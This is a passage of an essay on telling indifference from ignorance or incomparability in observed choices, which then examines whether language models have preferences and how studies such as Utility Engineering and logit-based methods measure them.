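| Can't compare the two fruits | 0.246 | 0.0098 | 0.246 |
| Prefers the apple but has no control over which box she takes | 0.246 | 0.0098 | 0.246 |

The last three rows are identical, so even a ratio of 4,000 to 1 against a preference that labels would reveal is no evidence for indifference over incomparability. To help distinguish those two, the observer would need the small-improvement test. The observer would also need to check that the chooser can take a particular box when asked.

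The ratio of 32 to 1 assumes that the observer had already picked out the apple as the fruit this person might prefer. If the orange was just as likely to be the favourite, the ratio in favour of some preference falls to about 16 to 1. The assumption that the chooser follows a preference 95 per cent of the time matters even more. If the chooser takes the apple seven times out of ten, the result favours indifference by about 11 to 1 over a preference followed 95 per cent of the time. But it slightly favours a preference followed only 70 per cent of the time over indifference, by 2.3 to 1. An observer who doesn't know how reliable an informed chooser would be should consider several levels of reliability before concluding that there is no preference.

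The calculation also assumes that people without a preference pick evenly, but an indifferent person may take the red box nine times out of ten out of habit. Assigning the apple to a box by coin flip keeps the observer from mistaking this habit for a liking for apples. If the chooser also split evenly between the colours before she saw the labels, and chose the apple nearly every time afterwards, the labels probably changed her choices.

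### When nobody can supply the information

An observer often has no way to label the boxes. She may have only a record of past choices, or the relevant facts may be unavailable to anyone. She then can't tell from an even split whether the agent is ignorant or indifferent, and her conclusion must depend on what she already believed about the agent. If she knows that nine people out of ten in a town strongly prefer one of these fruits to the other, and that the rest like them equally, she should think it 90 per cent likely that a stranger from the town is choosing out of ignorance, and watching the stranger choose ten times should not change that estimate.

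Her prior beliefs still matter even if she can run the test. If she initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the person prefers the apple, the nine apples raise it to 97 per cent, but they raise an initial chance of 1 per cent to only about 25 per cent.

Data about many people's choices can sometimes reveal that their preferences are incomplete. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility for each person, so two options may be impossible to rank if their ranges overlap. They show that aggregate choices put limits on these utilities, and that an observer can use an instrumental variable, roughly something unrelated to people's tastes, to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio. However, a voter who knows nothing about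 two candidates may be as open to irrelevant influences as one who knows both well and can't compare them, so this kind of incompleteness may come from ignorance.

### Deferring to better-informed selves

If an observer can't inform the agent, she can still consider what it would prefer if it were better informed. Even setting aside the objections to idealising people, the agent might learn many different things, and the resulting preferences may conflict. The 2026 forum essay *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* proposes a cautious rule for people who are unaware of many consequences of their actions. Under this rule, if all the better-informed versions of an agent would prefer *x* to *y*, their agreement is evidence in favour of *x*. If they disagree, the rule gives no answer. The agent doesn't have to know their reasons, just as a patient can rely on a doctor's advice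 without being able to reproduce the analysis.

One objection is that nobody can know what all these informed selves would think, particularly if they would use ideas the agent has never had. Sometimes, though, their agreement follows from the options alone. Dev's informed selves disagree about whether to take the red box, since some find the apple there and others find it in the blue one. But they all rank "look first, then choose" at least as high as "take the red box now", because the red box is still available after a look. An observer can therefore say that Dev has reason to look, even without probabilities for where the apple is. This assumes that looking doesn't remove any options or have serious consequences of its own.

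Agents should not copy every attitude of their informed selves. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe two gambles on a fair coin that have the same structure as Dev's boxes. One gives a slightly better prize if the coin lands heads, and the other gives that prize if it lands tails. The agent knows that its informed self will not be indifferent between the gambles, but the agent should be indifferent now.

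In another of their examples, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Its informed self, knowing how the coin will land, would certainly prefer one of the two bets to not betting. But if a winning bet pays £10 and a losing one costs £20, each bet loses £5 on average, so the agent should decline both. Hare uses another problem to argue similarly that what you have most reason to do may differ from what a fully informed, benevolent observer would want you to do. So a *reliable* choice may also come from missing information, and refusing the bet every time doesn't show that someone would rather keep her money than win £10.

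The answer is less clear when the informed self would have no preference. When Farah's boxes were closed, Hare favoured taking the one with £1 on it, but Bales and colleagues would let her take either. They hold that an option is rationally permissible if, in every possible case, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that Farah should care about the considerations behind her preferences, not only her overall ranking. Their example is a choice between becoming a lawyer and a poet, but the same reasoning applies to her. Her family feelings favour neither closed box, so she should choose based on the money, as Hare thought.

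The urns raise a related problem about belief, because the agent knows that it will have no definite probability for a black marble once it hears which urn the coin selected. If it had to match its informed self's beliefs in advance, it would have to give up its present probability of one half, even though the coin is fair. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, rejects that requirement and proposes two weaker principles of deference. Agents with imprecise probabilities satisfy both, so they can treat their informed selves as experts even though they may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence.

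### Learning what one prefers

An agent may also lack a preference because it hasn't finished forming one. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model someone who gradually learns to rank options that she couldn't compare before. She never reverses a ranking she has made, and after finitely many steps she can rank every option. But her initial preferences don't determine her final ranking. If she starts out unable to compare any two of three options, she may arrive at any of six complete rankings.

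Suppose Farah decides after a month that she prefers the letters to the ring. This doesn't show that she preferred them all along and was only missing some fact, because on this model she could just as consistently have come to prefer the ring. Her later preference is good evidence about an earlier one only if she would probably have reached it by other routes too. The same condition applies when someone's preference could depend on the order in which they learn facts.

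Thinking about one's values can be useful, much as gathering facts is. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for what they call value refinement, which means distinguishing more specific versions of an option and working out how much each is worth. Suppose an agent values an option at 5 because it hasn't noticed that the option has two equally likely versions, worth 7 and 3. Once it distinguishes them, it can choose the version worth 7. The agent need not know beforehand which versions it will find. It should expect to gain from reflection that takes no time or effort, provided it thinks the versions might differ in value and doesn't expect refinement to raise or lower the option's average value.

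Refinement may remove the need to compare things that seem incomparable. Farah might realise that she values the letters for her grandmother's words and the ring because her grandfather made it. If she is allowed to copy the letters before giving them up, taking the ring could give her most of what she wanted from both. London and Mohseni show that reflection can reveal an option that is at least as good in every respect that matters to the agent, but it may also leave the conflict as it was. Someone who pays for time to think may therefore already know the relevant facts about the world, such as what is in each box, and still be working out what she wants.

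### Explaining every oddity by ignorance

People are always ignorant of something, so an observer can blame any strange choice on missing information. If someone still chooses evenly after reading the labels, perhaps she doesn't know how the apple tastes. If she tastes it and still chooses evenly, perhaps she doesn't know how she will feel about it tomorrow. Explaining her choices this way is the same mistake as defending a person's rationality by inventing a new taste for each of her choices.

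A hypothesis that doesn't specify the missing information is much harder to refute, but the observer also learns less when it succeeds. Suppose his hypothesis is only that the chooser prefers the apple and lacks some information. He gives equal probability to two possibilities: that the labels would tell her what she needs to know, and that they would make no difference. The probability that she chooses the apple nine times out of ten is then the average of 0.315 and 0.0098, or about 0.162. That result favours ignorance over indifference by only about 17 to 1, instead of 32 to 1. If the labelled choices split evenly, the evidence against ignorance is just 2 to 1, instead of 4,000 to 1.

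An observer who thinks that ignorance explains a choice should therefore name the missing fact and say how the agent would choose if she knew it. For example, he might claim that she doesn't know which box holds the apple and would choose that box if she did. He can test this claim by labeling the boxes. If the labels don't change her choices, he may still propose that she lacks some other fact, but he needs independent evidence, such as a question she keeps asking or a similar person whose choices changed after learning that fact.

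## Whether language models have preferences to interpret

Asking what information an agent lacks only makes sense if the agent has preferences that the information would serve. We can usually assume that people have such preferences, but it is less obvious that language models do.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The program then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, "long explanations of AI are" has a 0.4 probability of continuing with "dull", and 0.3 each for "fascinating" and "irrelevant". A program that always selects the most probable token will write "dull" every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, selecting tokens at random but favouring the more probable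 ones. The same question can therefore get different answers even though the model has not changed.

Developers first train a model to predict existing text, most of it written by people. If people often write that they like apples, the model will tend to write this too, whether or not it likes anything. Developers then fine-tune the model by having people or other AI systems rate its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. A chatbot may write that it loves helping because raters preferred such answers. Users can also ask it to write as a pirate or a nun, and it will express tastes that fit the character.

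### Which entity would have the preferences

Suppose a user lets a chatbot choose between writing a poem and fixing a computer program. (Tasks make a better test than fruit, because the chatbot will carry out the task it picks but will never eat an apple.) In one conversation it picks the poem. In another, the user has asked it to play a gruff engineer, and it picks the program. There are at least three candidates for the agent that made these choices:

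| Possible agent | What it is | What the two choices show |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained network, which is the same in every conversation | One agent chose differently on two occasions, so it may have no settled preference |
| The assistant | The helpful character that the model usually plays after fine-tuning | It chose the poem, and the engineer's choice was only a performance |
| The character in one conversation | Whatever speaker the text of that conversation has produced | Two agents made one choice each, and both may have definite preferences |

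Goldstein calls the first candidate the agent of the model and the last the agent of the context. The latter idea resembles a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who compare a chatbot to a device that plays roles and has no fixed psychology of its own.

An interpreter has to decide whether a chatbot's preferences belong to the model or to the character it is playing before counting choices, because this determines which choices belong to the same agent. If the preferences a chatbot shows in some conversations predict its choices in others, whatever character it is playing, it makes sense to attribute them to the model. If they predict only its later choices in the same conversation, the character is the better candidate.

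What counts as the agent could also matter morally. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Anthropic announced that these chatbots could leave persistently abusive conversations, mainly as part of its research on the possible welfare of AI systems. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, objected that leaving could be "akin to unintended suicide". The worry is serious if the agent exists only within one conversation. If the agent is the model, which keeps running in other conversations, ending one is more like leaving a room.

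### The interpretationist case

According to interpretationism, the view associated with Davidson and Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take this to mean, roughly, that the explanation is simpler than its rivals and accurately predicts what the system would do in many different circumstances. A falling apple doesn't want to reach the ground, on this view, because gravity is just as simple an explanation and makes better predictions. But when a woman buys a cup of coffee, an explanation based on her cells would be far more complicated than "she wanted coffee" and not much more accurate.

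Lederman and Mahowald apply this standard to an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked it to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Marion Starlight is plausibly Robespierre. If we suppose GPT-4 intended the name to stand for him, we can explain what it wrote and predict its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight.

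The example is meant to challenge the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain most of the new sentences that models produce, because the words and structure of those sentences come from human text. But the name "Marion Starlight" presumably never referred to Robespierre in the model's training data. They consider whether the name might get its reference from the intentions of the developers, the user or the reader, and find problems with each. They conclude only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

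Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's sentence "I would rather write the poem" does not report a preference. But interpretationists dispute the premise that models lack such intentions.

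Even if GPT-4 did intend the name to refer to Robespierre, we would learn little about its preferences. The user had asked for an invented name, so we need only attribute to GPT-4 a desire to do as the user asked. Similarly, Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if a human produced such text, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative responses. A desire to cooperate would explain much of what chatbots write, but we could not infer from it which task a chatbot would choose if the user had no preference.

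### Inner representations and stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein set two tests for whether a language model has beliefs and desires. It must have internal states that represent the world, and it must have stable dispositions to act. They conclude that language models pass the first test, and that it remains an open question whether they pass the second.

Their main example for the first test is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce mostly legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different piece on a square, the model's moves changed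 to suit the altered board, which shows that the model was using this information. The model also played equally well after openings left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a good way to predict words. For instance, learning some physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook.

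The second test, for stable dispositions, is harder to pass, because a model can represent a board without wanting to win. The best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which are language models connected to tools such as code editors. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, test it and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say the agent wants the program to work and believes the error is in a particular file. But the user supplied the goal, and the agent often starts the next session with no memory of it. Raphaël Millière has also argued that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

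Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability, because a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two responses. One is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own desires, so a chatbot playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it.

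These responses have very different consequences for an interpreter. If every conversation has its own agent, the record of each agent's choices will usually be short. But the interpreter can restart a conversation from any point and continue it differently, which nobody can do with a person. This lets her find out directly what the agent would have done given other evidence, as Lewis's formula for fit requires.

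If a chatbot's goal is to please the user, it may have picked the poem because the user seemed to like poetry, much as the guest took the red box because her host was holding it out. This hypothesis could explain almost any choice, since almost any answer might please somebody. To test it, an observer would have to say in advance what would please a particular user, and then see whether the chatbot's choices change when the user's apparent tastes do.

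### Whether next-word prediction rules out preferences

Goldstein argues that no amount of extra training could give a next-word predictor coherent preferences. Suppose somebody asks a model to choose between an apple and an orange, between an orange and a pear, and between a pear and an apple, each time in a new conversation. The probabilities of its answers reflect four possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
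|---|---|
| Apple, orange, pear | 0.4 |
| Orange, pear, apple | 0.2 |
| Pear, apple, orange | 0.2 |
| Pear, orange, apple | 0.2 |

Apple is above orange in the first and third rankings, so the model answers "apple" to the first question with a probability of 0.6. Likewise, it answers "orange" to the second and "pear" to the third, each with a probability of 0.6. A program that always selects the more probable answer will therefore choose in a circle, as Cyril did, and could lose money on repeated swaps. A program that samples its answers will choose in a circle 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28 per cent of the time, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

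This shows that next-word prediction allows intransitive preferences, but it doesn't show that next-word prediction guarantees them. If one ranking had a probability above one half, a program that always selected the more probable answer would follow that ranking every time. Goldstein points out that training discourages extreme predictions, but a probability of 0.6 is not extreme. He also assumes that the model's answers to related questions all reflect one set of probabilities, as they do in the table. He concedes that a model could avoid some incoherent answers by violating this assumption, though he expects it would then predict text less accurately.

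Sampling can also be compatible with a definite ranking. If the noisy-rationality formula, given some set of utilities, predicts the probabilities of a language model's answers, sampling among those answers is noisily rational choice. Goldstein mentions this possibility but does not pursue it. The model in the table does not fit the formula. The formula predicts that an agent that takes apples over oranges 60 per cent of the time, and oranges over pears 60 per cent of the time, will take apples over pears 69 per cent of the time. This model does so only 40 per cent of the time. We therefore have to measure a model's choices to find out whether it has a noisy ranking or none.

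Goldstein also objects that sampling is not really choosing. On his account, people combine their beliefs and desires to estimate how attractive each option is, whereas a language model's output depends on how probable each piece of text is. The probability of "an apple or an orange" is the sum of the probabilities of the two fruits, but the value of getting one or the other is an average of their values, so we cannot treat a token's probability as a measure of how much the model wants something.

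That seems right, but something like a desire might still help to determine the probabilities. Saying that a model wrote "poem" because that was the most probable token doesn't explain why it was the most probable. Similarly, we can say that a woman reached for the red box because her muscles contracted, and she may still have wanted the apple. Goldstein accepts that a network could in principle contain beliefs and desires that control its token probabilities. He replies that its outputs would still be too incoherent to count as rational action, so this objection depends on the argument about intransitivity.

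Goldstein also recognises that his argument may not apply within a single conversation. A model that can see it has chosen apples over oranges and oranges over pears can then choose apples over pears. The character in one conversation may therefore have coherent preferences even if the model doesn't. But this coherence is weak evidence that the preferences existed beforehand. The model may have given its first answer by chance and stuck to it only because it was in the text. An observer can check by restarting the conversation several times. If the model sticks to whichever fruit it picks first, just as consistently for oranges as for apples, it probably had no preference between the two to begin with.

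### Looking inside the model

Because a model's outputs have many possible explanations, some philosophers want evidence about its internal states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a program would keep a running record of another system's goals, beliefs and probabilities. During a game of chess, the program might log the goal of winning, then a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

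Such a log would have to distinguish goals from beliefs. A model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one. It is important to know which, and we could not determine this just by finding the concept of an earthquake in the network's activity.

Chalmers observes that interpreting an AI system is closer to Lewis's thought experiment than interpreting a person is. Researchers can know nearly everything about a model's network and can check what it would do in other conditions, whereas nobody knows every physical fact about Karl. Systems called "language agents" are easier still to interpret. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the best candidate for a language agent's belief is a sentence in its memory, which is written in ordinary language.

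Current methods are much better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found the part of a model that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location and changed the location to Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers gave it the opening "Rome has a tower called", the model did not complete it with "the Eiffel Tower", so the new belief, if it was one, was fragile. More reliable editing could also help researchers study preferences. If they could change only a model's belief about which box held the apple, they could see whether its choice of box changed. This would help to distinguish a model like Ann from one like Ben without relying on what either says about itself.

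Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers cannot identify a mental state from internal activity alone. Their example is accepting a claim, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she is in court. Belief and acceptance can both influence what someone does, so a probe might not distinguish them. To tell them apart, we have to see whether the state changes with the evidence or with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think the same is true of desires, and recommend testing models with different prompts, tools, instructions and amounts of earlier conversation.

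Chalmers's account of goals supports this reply. On one principle he discusses, a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. So a researcher has to check behaviour before calling an internal state a desire. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough. Researchers therefore need evidence about both behaviour and internal states. Friedman and Duede do not object to studying a model's internal states as long as behavioural tests come first.

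### Strange behaviour and the principle of humanity

An interpreter will still meet behaviour that makes no sense as the pursuit of any goal. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare this with the long-standing problem in the social sciences of how to understand strange practices in other cultures, and whether it is ever right to call them irrational. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches developed there, which allow for more than one kind of explanation. They think these approaches can also help us recognise when behaviour really is irrational and a non-rational explanation is better.

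The reversal curse, an error that Goldstein mentions, seems to be such a case. A model that had learned the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. It had probably learned to predict the words in only one order. This explains the error better than the charitable interpretation that the model wanted to keep the name secret, because it would have told anyone who asked about Tereshkova that she was the first woman in space. It also fits the fact that the same failure affected many unrelated subjects and became less common in larger models.

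Social scientists have an advantage over people who interpret AI, however. Members of every culture get hungry, grow up among other people and know that they will die. The principle of humanity relies on such similarities, especially in Grandy's version. A language model has learned from human writing, so its *concepts* may be close to ours, but it has never been hungry. If it writes that it longs for an apple, we have much less reason to believe it than if a person wrote it.

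Lewis's version is easier to extend to language models because it allows for the agent's history, which for a model is mainly its training. Developers repeatedly adjusted the model to produce answers that raters liked, so a tendency to seek approval would make more sense than a craving for fruit. But when we judge what a person's upbringing would lead her to want, we can draw on our experience of many other people. We have little comparable experience of what training does to a network, and a model's own statements are a poor substitute because training shaped those too.

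Friedman and Duede discuss "mindshaping", another way in which humans come to share attitudes. According to theories of mindshaping, we attribute desires to people partly to predict what they will do, but we also hold people to the attitudes we attribute to them and teach children to behave accordingly. If a girl says she wants a dog, her parents expect her to walk it. Developers do something similar when they train a model to act like an assistant with certain values. If the training works, their description of the assistant may become a reliable guide to what the model does, even though it was inaccurate when they wrote it. Friedman and Duede think this would require "enculturation", meaning that language models would have to take part in human practices and respond to their norms.

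Our ordinary concept of desire may not clearly apply to language models. Chalmers suggests using broader concepts that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70. An observer could then ask whether a chatbot has a stable tendency to choose poems over programs without first deciding whether it *wants* anything. But she would have less reason to assume that its goals resemble human ones, and would have to rely more on how its choices change when she varies the character it plays, the wording and the information it receives.

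## Measuring a language model's preferences when its answers vary

Chatbots usually sample their answers, so researchers test for a stable tendency by asking many times and looking for a pattern. Most use forced choices, which offer two options and require the model to name one.

### From forced choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set the pattern for much of this work. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They put these to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their procedure has five steps:

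1. Label two outcomes A and B, ask the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and tell it to answer with one letter.
2. Collect ten independent answers.
3. Swap the two outcomes and collect ten more answers.
4. Pool all 20 answers into one proportion for the pair.
5. After many pairs, find the utilities that best predict these proportions, and test them on pairs left out of the calculation.

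Asking about every pair would take about 2.5 million answers, so an algorithm selects the pairs that are likely to be most informative.

The formula for fitting the utilities is a relative of the noisy-rationality formula. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the model names whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

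P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and each σ² is 0.5, the model picks *x* 84 per cent of the time. If it picks each outcome half the time, the formula gives them the same mean.

### What a 50 per cent split can hide

Suppose a model has to choose between writing a poem and fixing a program, and always names whichever comes first in the list. The poem wins all ten times when it comes first and never when it comes second. Each task wins half of the 20 comparisons, so the fitted scale puts them level. Other patterns would give the same result:

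| How the model answers | Poem chosen when it comes first | Poem chosen when it comes second | Poem chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Always names the second option | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Answers at random | About 5 of 10 | About 5 of 10 | About 50% |

The separate figures in the first row show only that the position of the tasks determined the answer, so we can't yet say how the model ranks the tasks, or whether it ranks them at all. You can't see this in the pooled figure, which looks like indifference in every row.

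The model may even prefer the poem. Suppose that, in the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, the poem is worth 1 more than the program, but coming first is worth 5. The model then picks the poem 99.8 per cent of the time when the poem comes first and 1.8 per cent when it comes second, or 51 per cent overall. Its 20 answers will match the first row exactly about four times out of five. Without the order effect, it would pick the poem 73 per cent of the time.

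To separate the possible explanations, a researcher has to change the options:

| Why the model always names the first task | If one task becomes slightly better | If the model gets full details of both tasks | If one task becomes plainly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks them equal and breaks ties by position | Takes the better task in both orders | Still names the first | Takes the other task in both orders |
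| It slightly prefers one, but position counts for more | May still name the first | May still name the first | Takes the other task in both orders |
| It can't compare them | May still name the first | May still name the first | Takes the other task in both orders |
| It cares about some detail that the question leaves out | May still name the first | Takes the same task in both orders | Takes the other task in both orders |
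| It ignores what the tasks are | Still names the first | Still names the first | Still names the first |

The researcher should also list option B before option A in some questions, because the model may favour a letter rather than a position. None of these tests can distinguish a slight preference from incomparability, but the model's token probabilities sometimes can.

### How *Utility Engineering* treated order effects

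Mazeika and colleagues found that even the best models they tested sometimes showed order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite across the two orders, it often answered "A" both times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpreted this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither".

The first of two pieces of evidence is that the fitted utilities predict held-out answers much better if the researcher averages over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. But averaging would help whatever caused the order effect, because an outcome's position is unrelated to its value. The improvement shows that researchers should remove the effect, not that the model uses it to express anything.

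In the second piece of evidence, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. This rules out the last row of the table, since its answers depended on the options. But these changes in the sum are too large to show that GPT-4o was exactly indifferent at $3,000. An agent that was should switch to the money at $3,100. If GPT-4o answered "A" at every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, it might be unable to compare cars with money, or its habit of answering "A" might outweigh a modest preference. The question also didn't say what kind of car was on offer. A researcher could test whether that mattered by describing the car and seeing whether the range of sums at which GPT-4o always answers "A" became narrower.

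*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses nearly the same question but varies one option in steps while keeping the other fixed. Small enough steps would show how wide the range is.

### From coherent answers to values

The main finding of *Utility Engineering* is that larger and more capable models give more coherent answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if coin tosses had decided the answers. Larger models also answered more decisively, and a single utility scale predicted their answers more accurately. They also valued each lottery closer to the average value of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and they concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

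Some of these apparent values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country, then looked for the numbers of lives in different countries that had equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life.

The answers were not random, but their coherence is weaker evidence of values than it seems. A model that only repeated what people usually say would also consistently rank a fall in poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike. The question also asks about the "implied" state of the world, so a model may rank one piece of news above another because of what it infers from the news. In that case, its utilities partly reflect its beliefs.

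Coherence doesn't show whose values the scale represents, either. In the same study, a language model answered as American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. So the method can produce a systematic scale for a character the model is merely playing.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) presents similar evidence from two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted which tasks it would choose. Strengthening activity in this direction while the model read a task strongly affected which task it completed. When the model was playing an evil character, the same intervention made it more evil, which suggests that the direction represents what the current character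 favours.

Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisive answers as a sign that preferences are complete, although a forced choice doesn't let a model answer that two options are incomparable. The greater decisiveness of larger models is still informative, because it means that fewer of their comparisons come out near 50 per cent. Any of the explanations in the table could apply to the comparisons that still do.

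### Utilities from token probabilities

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't have to estimate them from repeated answers. Before selecting a token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the rule for turning logits into probabilities is exactly the noisy-rationality formula. The logit takes the place of expected utility, and β is 1 divided by the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

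This equivalence holds for every token, even "dull" at the end of a sentence about AI, so the scores are only evidence of preferences if they behave properly from one menu to the next. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested twelve models on choices between investments, each described by its expected return and its risk (the standard deviation of the return). They checked six requirements, scoring each from 0 to 1:

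| Requirement | What the model should do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the permitted letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical investments equal probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles across separate questions | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through a tie as one option gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
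| Independence | Keep the same odds between two options when a plainly worse third joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

"Completeness" here means only keeping to the menu, so a perfect score doesn't rule out incomparability.

Reflexivity scores are the most useful for interpreting order effects, because they come from choices between two identical investments, neither of which can be better. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means that they gave nearly all the probability to one letter instead of splitting it evenly. This supports part of what Mazeika and colleagues say about indifference.

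Order effects are a sign that a comparison is close, but not that it is exactly tied. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models pairs of investments in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which shows that its choice depended on position. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where one had a higher return and the other less risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the fitted scale rated the two equally. In the other 58 per cent of these supposedly equal comparisons, the model picked the same investment both times, so options that tie on a fitted scale may not tie in the model's choices.

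A researcher can use logits to separate a model's preference between two tasks from its preference for whichever option comes first. For the model that values the poem at 1 more than the program and values first place at 5, the first option's logit is 5 + 1 = 6 higher than the second's when the poem comes first, and 5 − 1 = 4 higher when the program comes first. Half the difference between 6 and 4 is 1, the preference for the poem, and half their sum is 5, the value of first place. This method reveals the preference for the poem even though the model would almost always name the first option. If the measured preference between the tasks were zero and stayed at zero when the researcher slightly improved one of them, incomparability would be more likely than a hidden preference.

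After this correction, all twelve models turned out to dislike risk. Buchanan and Foster describe the value of an investment with expected return *m* and standard deviation *s*, both in per cent, as

*V* = *m* − *r* × (*m*² + *s*²),

where a higher *r* means a stronger dislike of risk. Their estimates of *r* run from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Consider a risky investment with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and a safer one with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. For Qwen they are worth 6.9 and 4.6, so it should take the risky one. For Ministral they are worth −1.4 and 3.6, so it should take the safer one.

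The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have particular attitudes to risk. When the target for *r* was 0.0045, the method estimated 0.00456 from questions the model had not seen in training. This is a good check because researchers seldom know the correct answer when they measure preferences. But it applies only to choices between investments that a model makes with a single token.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

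Even without an order effect, a model may give different answers to the same question. Most researchers assume that the model has one ranking and that the variation is noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

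Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, it should pick *x* over *z* at least as often as the higher of those two proportions. A single ranking satisfies this condition if the noise is the same for every item. Suppose instead that a model uses one of two rankings each time it answers:

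| Ranking, best first | How often the model uses it |
|---|---|
| Poem, story, program | 60% |
| Story, program, poem | 40% |

The model picks the poem over the story 60 per cent of the time, the story over the program every time, and the poem over the program only 60 per cent of the time. If it had one ranking and uniform noise, the first two results imply that it should pick the poem over the program every time.

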